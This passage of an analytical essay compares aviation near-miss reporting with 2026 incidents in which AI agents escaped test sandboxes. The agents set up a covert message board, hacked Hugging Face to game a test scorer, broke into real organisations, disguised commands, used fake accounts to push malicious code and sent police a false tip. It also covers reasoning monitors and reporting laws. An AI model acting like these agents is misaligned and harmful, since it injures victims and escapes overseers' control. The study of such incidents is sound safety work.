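The controllers in the airport's tower had recognised the danger years earlier. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in May 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that stretch of Route 4. It made further proposals in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying hotspots were for ground movement.

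The other organisations had too little information. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, could read its own pilots' reports but not the FAA's proximity data. The army did not take part in the data-sharing programme and had no system for analysing flight data from its helicopters. Until shortly before the accident, the helicopter's brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, who could spend only half his time on flight safety. The brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision.

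Helicopter crews often did not know they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. Telling people about their own near misses might therefore have removed some of the danger without moving the route.

Of the four steps of warning, sensing worked well, but reading was incomplete because no one examined all the records together. Controllers recognized the danger, but their managers did not act. Better sensors would therefore have helped far less here than against Volt Typhoon.

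On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged the FAA to close that stretch of Route 4 whenever planes were passing over it to use the runway. Three days later the FAA removed it from the charts altogether. The controllers had first asked for such a change more than a decade earlier.

The NTSB approved its final findings in January 2026. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* first lists the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to regularly review routes and data or act on recommendations. The NTSB also blamed excessive reliance on pilots' eyesight, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the heavy workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors.

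### The alarms on the night

An alarm sounded in the control tower less than half a minute before the collision. Controllers there heard it often, and it is audible behind 18 of the tower's radio transmissions in the previous half hour. According to research that Homendy cites, 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. With so many nuisance alerts, Axelsson would have expected the controller to ignore this one.

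The controller responded to the alarm in about six seconds, part of which he spent finishing an exchange with another helicopter. He asked the Black Hawk crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key, which blocked most of that instruction. The crew said they had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and he agreed. They did not know they were about to hit it. The NTSB thinks he expected the arrangement to work because it had worked so often before. The months of nuisance alerts do not seem to have caused the failure, since he heard the alarm and checked it, but the crew's familiar answer reassured him.

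False alarms did matter in the jet's cockpit, though indirectly. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. Normally it would then have ordered the pilots to climb or descend, but its designers had suppressed those orders below 900 feet during a descent, partly to avoid nuisance alerts near airports. The NTSB believes the crew would probably have obeyed such an order, which might have prevented the collision. In simulations of the accident with a newer system, allowing orders down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. Like the exceptions security teams add to their detection rules, the 900-foot limit was a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but it also blocked a real one.

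### How survival lowers concern

Army crews had also developed shortcuts. One Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered a controller's traffic advisory before he had seen the aircraft, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB thinks the instructor on the Black Hawk probably had the same habit. FAA rules required pilots to see the other aircraft first, but the shortcut saved time and nothing bad had happened.

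This drift is an example of the normalisation of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The design did not allow for any damage, but each shuttle had come home safely, so NASA and the booster's manufacturer gradually came to treat it as an acceptable risk. On Vaughan's account, each decision seemed reasonable in light of the one before, and they were not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

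The night before the Challenger launch, engineers who were worried about the cold looked only at the near misses, the earlier flights with damaged O-rings, and found no clear link between temperature and damage. The link appeared when the presidential commission that investigated the accident included the flights without damage. All four of the coldest flights had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

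*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on how people respond to near misses. In one study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one. In a later experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more inclined to choose the riskier option. Reading about the near misses made its members feel safer without lowering their estimate of the odds of failure by as much.

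A survived incident is some evidence of safety, but usually less than it feels like. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each very close encounter near the airport had a 1% chance of ending in a collision, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 85 without one would be

0.99⁸⁵ ≈ 0.43.

The chance of having no collisions would therefore be almost 50%. But at about two such encounters a month, the same risk would produce a collision about every four years on average, which no regulator would accept.

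Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that whether a near miss makes people complacent depends on how they interpret it. People take more risk if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, but are more likely to protect themselves if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. An AI company that describes a rogue agent as "contained" encourages people to see a disaster that did not occur, even when only luck limited the damage. People are more likely to see how close the disaster came if the incident report includes what would have happened had one more safeguard failed.

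### Who has to act

Where reporting worked, an analyst had the job of reading each report and sent the problem to somebody who could fix it. Near Washington, separate offices examined separate records, and nobody was required to combine them or answer the controllers' proposals. The difference suggests that near-miss reports improve safety when a named body must read them and look for trends, and has the power to force a change.

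A rival explanation is that repainting an X is easy, whereas moving Route 4 would have inconvenienced military, police and medical helicopters around a very busy airport. The Aviation Safety Reporting System did not prevent the collision either, although it had received a report in July 2015 of a near miss between a helicopter and an aeroplane circling to land on runway 33, the approach that the jet was making in 2025. NASA, which runs the system, has no authority to correct the hazards it finds. The FAA had that authority, but the organisation that would have had to move the route was also responsible for keeping traffic moving. Having somebody read the reports may be enough to get easy repairs made, but disruptive ones also need somebody who can overrule the people they would inconvenience.

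The NTSB's recommendations mostly concern the earlier steps. It wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. It also wants the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit how the FAA's air traffic organisation manages safety. These changes would not guarantee that the FAA acts on the next proposal from a control tower, and the NTSB cannot force it to. Rules that require companies to report AI incidents could likewise fail to ensure that anyone acts on the reports.

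Aviation hazards also tend to stay in the same place, an advantage that defenders against a coordinated AI threat may lack. Two crews made the same mistake above the same mountain within six weeks, and the near miss of 2013 happened in the same area as the collision of 2025. Past reports are therefore a good guide to where the next accident will be. An adversary, however, can read the reports and choose a method that does not appear in them. Near-miss reporting should work best against careless agents that keep failing in the same ways. It should help against a coordinated campaign only to the extent that the campaign relies on weaknesses those agents have already exposed.

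## Who noticed the rogue AI agents of 2026, and how late

The FAA had years of radar tracks and pilots' reports before the collision near Washington, but AI companies had much less information when their agents began to misbehave in 2026. In most of the main incidents, weeks or months passed before anyone responsible understood what the agents had done.

Developers or evaluators were training or testing nearly all of these agents when the agents escaped the test environment or reached real systems from inside it. The agents were not self-sustaining populations, and the attack on Hugging Face tapered off as their runs ended. The incidents are early evidence of how well defenders detect rogue agents, but not of how years of endemic activity would affect an analyst, because each new case in 2026 was still newsworthy.

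Many incidents also came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour or to show the most dangerous things a model can do. Testers often switch off the filters that stop a commercial model from helping with a cyberattack, because the filters would hide what the model can do. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test if they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The rate of incidents in tests is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but someone still has to read the alerts the tests produce.

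### Alerts at OpenAI before the attack

In a technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI traces the attack's origins to May. Its agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to control their internet access, but many could fetch software packages from the same internal store. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, until they had an improvised message board. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed activity on the board and some forbidden internet use, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board in early July.

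On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They also saw the agents using the store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it stopped working. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions and told the supplier about the flaw. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt store.

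Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June, a tool detected the activity, and staff read the alert and recognised that agents were communicating, but did not see what this might lead to. Most likely, staff expected hacking during a test of hacking ability, so the evaluation seemed to explain the network scan, much as cholera seemed to explain the deaths in Meliandou. Staff could make this mistake even if they were not tired of alerts.

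The responders treated the early July break-in as an ordinary server compromise. They repaired the server, but agents soon found a new way to communicate. The research model behind most of the later attack had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet access were available. OpenAI found that more serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. The missed warnings may therefore have made the next incident worse.

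### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a new board between 8 and 13 July. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others, and about 700 joined the attack.

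Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks were ones that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. The attack is probably the closest real event so far to a coordinated AI threat, because hundreds of agents worked together for days. But their goal was a test score, and the damage was limited.

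The agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. By Monday afternoon, the company's security team had detected them and cut off network access. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses a language model to separate real signals from the "daily noise" of security alerts, and connections between those signals revealed the break-in. This is some of the best evidence from 2026 for the sharpening view, because a triage system for ordinary security alerts helped catch hundreds of AI agents within about two days, while the median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases lasted 14 days.

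Hugging Face published a longer, less flattering timeline on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals, but the company did not raise their priority as it should have or connect them while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if somebody connected the signals only near the end. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

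Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. It reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its own data.

Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents attacking the company's own systems. This activity had not contributed to the Hugging Face attack. The responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. They warned Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

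OpenAI connected its agents to the attack nine days after they broke into Hugging Face's servers and almost eight weeks after agents first exploited the store to reach the internet. An alert about something else prompted the discovery. Once the two companies compared their findings, they made the connection in less than a day. Each had evidence the other lacked, which supports the sharpening view's emphasis on sharing.

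### Cases that came to light later

When Anthropic reviewed its records after the attack, it found that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed the cases on 30 July.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a December 2026 opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, adds that the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. It also reports that a security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious software package from the tests. It is debatable whether a model is rogue if it attacks a real company it was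 told was imaginary. Either way, Anthropic did not notice what had happened until it went back to check.

That review did not find a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that nobody detected the tip for 72 days. It was already 12 days old when Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins. The July review concerned cybersecurity tests, so it may not have covered the run that produced the tip.

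Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. *The Tireless Threat* explains that the testers had given a fictional target an internet address that matched a real company's and mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later confirmed that the agent had opened non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI told the Australian authorities about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

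Accounts conflict on when OpenAI found out about the intrusion. *The Tireless Threat* dates the detection to three months before the notification, which would mean that OpenAI knew almost at once and the warning failed at the last step, because OpenAI did not tell the victim at that point. More monitoring would not help with that kind of failure. It would help if OpenAI found the intrusion only in a later review, because the delay would then have come from sensing or triage.

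Transluce, an independent laboratory that studies AI oversight, found some of OpenAI's other incidents. It reported in September that OpenAI's agents had tried to take data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a digital library at the University of New Mexico and the website Data USA. The activity went back to at least March. This suggests that outside groups can also discover what a developer's agents have done.

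In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge, with some safeguards switched off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm.

In the most serious of these runs, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. According to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, the agent researched the project's maintainer and created fake accounts to make its proposal seem independently supported. It also messaged real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run the code. The maintainer refused, and did not need to know that an AI was behind the accounts to do so,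 because bad code from pushy strangers is a familiar problem in open-source software. Ordinary defences can stop a rogue agent without anyone recognising it as one, but then nobody raises a warning. In this case, AISI published the episode on 4 August and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left and notify the people affected.

The table lists the delays. Some are measured to the date of detection and others to the date of disclosure, because developers have not always published when they found out.

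| Incident | First act | Who noticed or disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board inside OpenAI | 12 May | An internal team, around 26 May; incident-response leaders, by 20 July | About 2 weeks; up to 69 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | About 2 days; 9 days |
| Anthropic models in three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a review in late July | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
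| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Disclosed by Anthropic | 72 days to detection |
| Gemini in three companies | May | Google disclosed it on 18 September | About 4 months to disclosure |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | 84 days to notification |
| AISI's test runs | July | A maintainer refused the code; AISI disclosed the runs on 4 August | 5 weeks at most to disclosure |

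Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion it detected, was by far the quickest to notice one. It had an easier task than the developers because the agents had no legitimate reason to be on its servers and no hacking test was running there to explain their behaviour. Its case may also look better than average because the attack was noisy. The agents performed about 17,600 recorded actions, whereas an agent that opens a few files in a statistics portal leaves much less to find.

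### What changed after the disclosures

The clearest evidence for the view that incidents sharpen warning is that one incident led developers to search for others. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI made disclosures within two weeks of one another, and Google followed in September. Anthropic's earlier cases were already in its records, but it had not looked for them. The reviews improved triage and recognition without any new monitoring tools, but they depended on the records still existing. If logs were deleted after 90 days, the evidence of an April break-in would have been disappearing by late July.

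Developers also added monitoring. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text for signs of deception, theft or attempts to get around a safeguard. OpenAI already had such monitors, but it had used them mainly on agents that wrote code for its own staff, and they did not cover the evaluations in which the attack began. The company is now extending them to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools.

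OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI was assessing its own monitoring and already knew what to look for. An earlier alert would not have been enough, since people read the 27 June alert and let the evaluation continue.

A change to the rules for responders may therefore matter more. They now have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false positive, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This reverses the default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. The rule has not faced constant incidents in 2026. One severe alert a week would cause little disruption, but if ten arrived every day, pauses could hold up much of the company's research, and staff would have a strong incentive to raise the threshold or to declare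 false positives quickly.

OpenAI is also setting tripwires similar to honeypots. One might be a fake password that no agent has a legitimate reason to use. The company also plans to base escalation on a list of behaviours, including unauthorised coordination between agents. This addresses the mistake of 27 June, because messages between isolated agents would require escalation even if a hacking test explained everything else.

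These improvements respond to agents that were fairly easy to catch. According to OpenAI, the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and there was little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. A monitor that reads reasoning works well on such agents but might not detect agents that leave their plans out of their reasoning. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get.

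### More evidence than people could read

The lack of monitoring during the attack had little to do with habituation. OpenAI had not put its reasoning monitors where the agents were working, so there were no alerts from them to ignore. More incidents should lead companies to close such gaps, as this one led OpenAI to do. The alerts from the security tools are better evidence that frequent incidents dull people's response to warnings, because people saw those alerts and failed to grasp what they meant. Still, one company's mistakes over a few weeks cannot establish a trend.

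The later investigations revealed a more lasting problem, that people could not read the evidence unaided. At Hugging Face, staff used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They had first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands, so they switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. According to noze, the logs contained all the stolen passwords and keys, but a simple scan recovered only a quarter of them because the agents had disguised their traffic.

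Wijk and colleagues had around 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

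The assistants also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the assistant's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second assistant to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board. Wijk and colleagues did not catch an assistant lying, but are not confident they would have noticed.

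This is a problem for the sharpening view, which expects analysts to learn from each incident. They will learn less if they mostly read summaries by an AI that overlooks deception, and each new incident gives them more reason to rely on such summaries. Without AI, Wijk and colleagues could not have done the work in the time available and would have understood much less of what had happened.

Agents can also damage the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent disguised commands it was running. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. But if such tampering became common, defenders would build their baseline partly from records that agents had altered.

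Old incidents can also help new agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. If rogue activity were constant, later agents would have more of these leftovers to find.

### How many incidents there were

Axios reported in September that "tens of thousands" of incidents were under investigation. Many came from tests designed to make models misbehave, so an agent that broke a rule may have been doing what the test was meant to reveal. The figure shows how much material investigators had to sort through, not how many agents escaped.

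That volume would still be a burden. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 incidents each needed an hour's attention. Reading them all would take one person about 17 working years. Suppose also that 1% deserved an investigation like the one by Wijk and colleagues, in which three people spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing. Those 300 investigations would take about 25 working years and $120 million in processing. The largest AI companies could afford this, but they would first have to identify which 300 incidents deserved investigation.

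Public counts are much smaller and do not agree. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation, according to a TechRadar article by a Mitiga executive. He puts the true number at over 80 by his own tally. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. Manifold's ledger listed 59 public incidents by 30 October, but it covers more than a year and includes incidents other than escapes from tests. Mitiga and Manifold both sell security products, so they benefit if customers worry about rogue agents.

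None of these counts could serve as a baseline, because if disclosed incidents doubled next year, nobody could tell whether agents had misbehaved more often, developers had searched harder or companies had become more willing to publish. IT Brew reports that Manifold found 92% of the core details about how an agent was set up, such as its instructions and model version, were not fully public. An analyst at another company would therefore struggle to recognise the same agent there.

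Manifold's median of 70 days from the first act to public disclosure also probably understates the delay for recent incidents. An incident that began on 1 September could appear in a list compiled on 30 October only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. Incidents that take longer to disclose will be added later, and some may never be added. The latest incidents in the ledger would therefore show short delays even if detection had not improved.

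To test more fairly whether defenders are getting faster, researchers could take all the incidents that began in a given month, calculate the share that somebody detected within, say, 60 days, and repeat this for later months. They would have to wait long enough for the slow cases to surface, and they would need to know when each incident began and when the developer detected it. OpenAI published both dates for the Hugging Face attack, but for the Medicare portal even the month of detection is disputed.

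## Reporting and sharing arrangements for AI incidents

The number of rogue AI incidents can only be guessed unless developers report them to someone who can count and compare them. Under the sharpening view, repeated incidents should lead to such reporting, much as fraud gave banks a reason to keep paying for their sharing centre. By November 2026, governments and companies had adopted or proposed several AI reporting schemes, but most began before the summer's incidents, and the compulsory ones cover little except severe harm.

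### Legal duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest models need. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

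The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth does not require anyone to be hurt, and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

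The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it counted as the fourth kind of incident. That is debatable, because the agents tried to trick the test's automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. California may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the closest real event so far to a coordinated AI threat.

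New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Since August 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies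 out its own weights, and 15 days for most other harm. Companies that follow the code also supply data on near misses, but only those that seem connected to a serious incident.

Makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have a similar duty to report to national authorities, normally within 15 days. This duty will have little practical effect for some time, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

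### The ten federal practices

US federal agencies have relied on advice, including *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The NSA is the country's signals intelligence agency, and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps civilian organisations defend their networks. The title uses "super intelligence" because of an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov, directs agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.

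The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the limits their operator has set. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These definitions cover much less serious events than the state laws do, because an event can qualify without harming anyone.

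National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice that developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, meet their legal duties, and then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. Their reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, not just describe the break-in. Under the same advice, people should verify the key facts of an incident, and models from a different family should cross-check them. This cross-check would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, because their AI assistants shared a model with some of the attackers.

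The government had planned guidance of this kind before the summer's incidents, although the timing makes these practices look like a result of them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to include AI in national incident-response standards. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quoted that passage when they opened a NIST workshop on 14 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. NIST listed a Hugging Face employee among the panellists.

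NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, published on 2 November 2026, says that more than 400 people took part in the workshop and names information sharing as an area for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and set up a community where organisations can exchange lessons. Workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than human responders can react.

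NIST had reason to write the October practices anyway, but the summer's incidents probably influenced their contents. The practices advise developers to use infrastructure only once where possible, and to limit communication between agents "to prevent unauthorized coordination". OpenAI's agents had used their message board for that kind of coordination. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also cites a report that links the guidance to the escapes from test environments.

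### What the summer set in motion

The clearest product of the summer is an industry proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance published it on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced its role in the attack. The alliance has more than 120 member technology organisations and is associated with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Under the proposal, members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, the exchange might publish detection rules and tests that anyone could reuse, and no single vendor could control its findings (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

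Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable part, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. He added that developers often have no patch to issue for such behaviour and no signature to match. That makes a shared record of behaviour more useful than a list of flaws. But SAFE was still a draft when the alliance announced it, and reporting to it would be voluntary.

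In September Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill for a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks, ExecutiveGov reports. The board would have no regulatory power, much like the NTSB in aviation. Another Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. At a meeting on 12 November, its members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and similar organisations to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. Emil Michael, the vice chair, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. CNA links the pressure on the administration to the summer's incidents, but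 so far this pressure has led to discussions and no reporting requirements.

The White House launched a coordination group between AI developers and providers of essential services in mid-July, before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the group was not a response to the attack. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) traces it to an executive order in June. Its members share information about software flaws that AI systems have found, which helps them fix the flaws but leaves no record of what rogue agents have done.

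*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called for an AI threat fusion centre, where analysts would combine information from several organisations. It was published on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Hersman was responding to a dispute in June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model for more than two weeks and the two sides had no agreed procedure or shared facts. She was mainly concerned that hostile states and others might misuse powerful models. Companies know little about these threats because the relevant intelligence is classified. The centre could also compare evidence of rogue agents from different companies if its job were expanded to include that.

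There is therefore limited support for the view that frequent incidents sharpen warning, but four months is a short time. The first computer response team opened within weeks of the Morris worm, while aviation's reporting system did not receive its first report until 16 months after the TWA crash. If SAFE or a federal standard is running by the end of 2027, the incidents of 2026 will be much of the reason.

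The main schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Status in November 2026 | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | In force | Developers must tell the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Only if linked to a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Mostly no |
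| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Developers must tell a state office | 72 hours | Mostly no |
| Federal practices | Published | Developers may tell centres at NIST and the NSA | None that binds anyone | Yes |
| SAFE | Draft | Members may tell one another in confidence | Prompt notice to those affected | Yes |

The compulsory schemes would collect a handful of serious cases a year, which is too few to show what is normal. The schemes that would collect near misses depend on companies volunteering information that may embarrass them, so a company can follow the law without contributing any data on what is normal.

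### Who would read the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send and, from 2027, publish an anonymised annual summary. But the office mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters, and the law does not require it to have any particular number of AI specialists. New York's new office, by contrast, will deal mainly with AI developers.

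Under the federal practices, reports go to two existing centres. The practices are voluntary guidance, so they cannot give either centre a budget, and too many near-miss reports could overwhelm both, as software flaws overwhelmed NIST's vulnerability database. Aviation's reporting system, by contrast, has enough staff to screen every report.

Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found CISA "nowhere to be seen" in the plans for the task force. The omission is strange because CISA collects reports of cyberattacks from across the country. The agency helped write the October practices, so it still has some role in AI security. But if it doesn't help design the national reporting standards, they may fit badly with the reports it already receives.

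CISA's own compulsory scheme has been slow to arrive. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that it was still there on 11 November. Companies had objected to its scope and cost. Ransomware attacks were constant during those four years and the rule was still unfinished, so constant AI incidents may not lead to a faster reporting rule for AI.

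### The law that protects companies that share

American companies that share data on cyber threats rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) for legal protection. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the law's protections, including an exemption from antitrust law, confidential treatment of business information that companies give the government, and protection for legally privileged material. Without these, a company's lawyers might advise against sharing.

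The law lapsed during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026. Congress then extended it to the end of September and, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), again into December. As of mid-November, it was due to expire on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House had voted to extend it to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

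Industry associations say that another lapse in the US law on sharing threat data would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and patch software flaws. The associations want the law extended, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the lapse in 2025 appears to have had little effect on sharing. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law, and they might stop if it lapsed for good.

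Even if the law were permanent, it might not cover every AI incident, because it protects the sharing of information about cyber threats and defenses against them. An Anthropic model, for example, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Sending a false tip need not involve hacking, so a report of such an incident might well fall outside the law's protection.

### Whether reports could reveal a campaign

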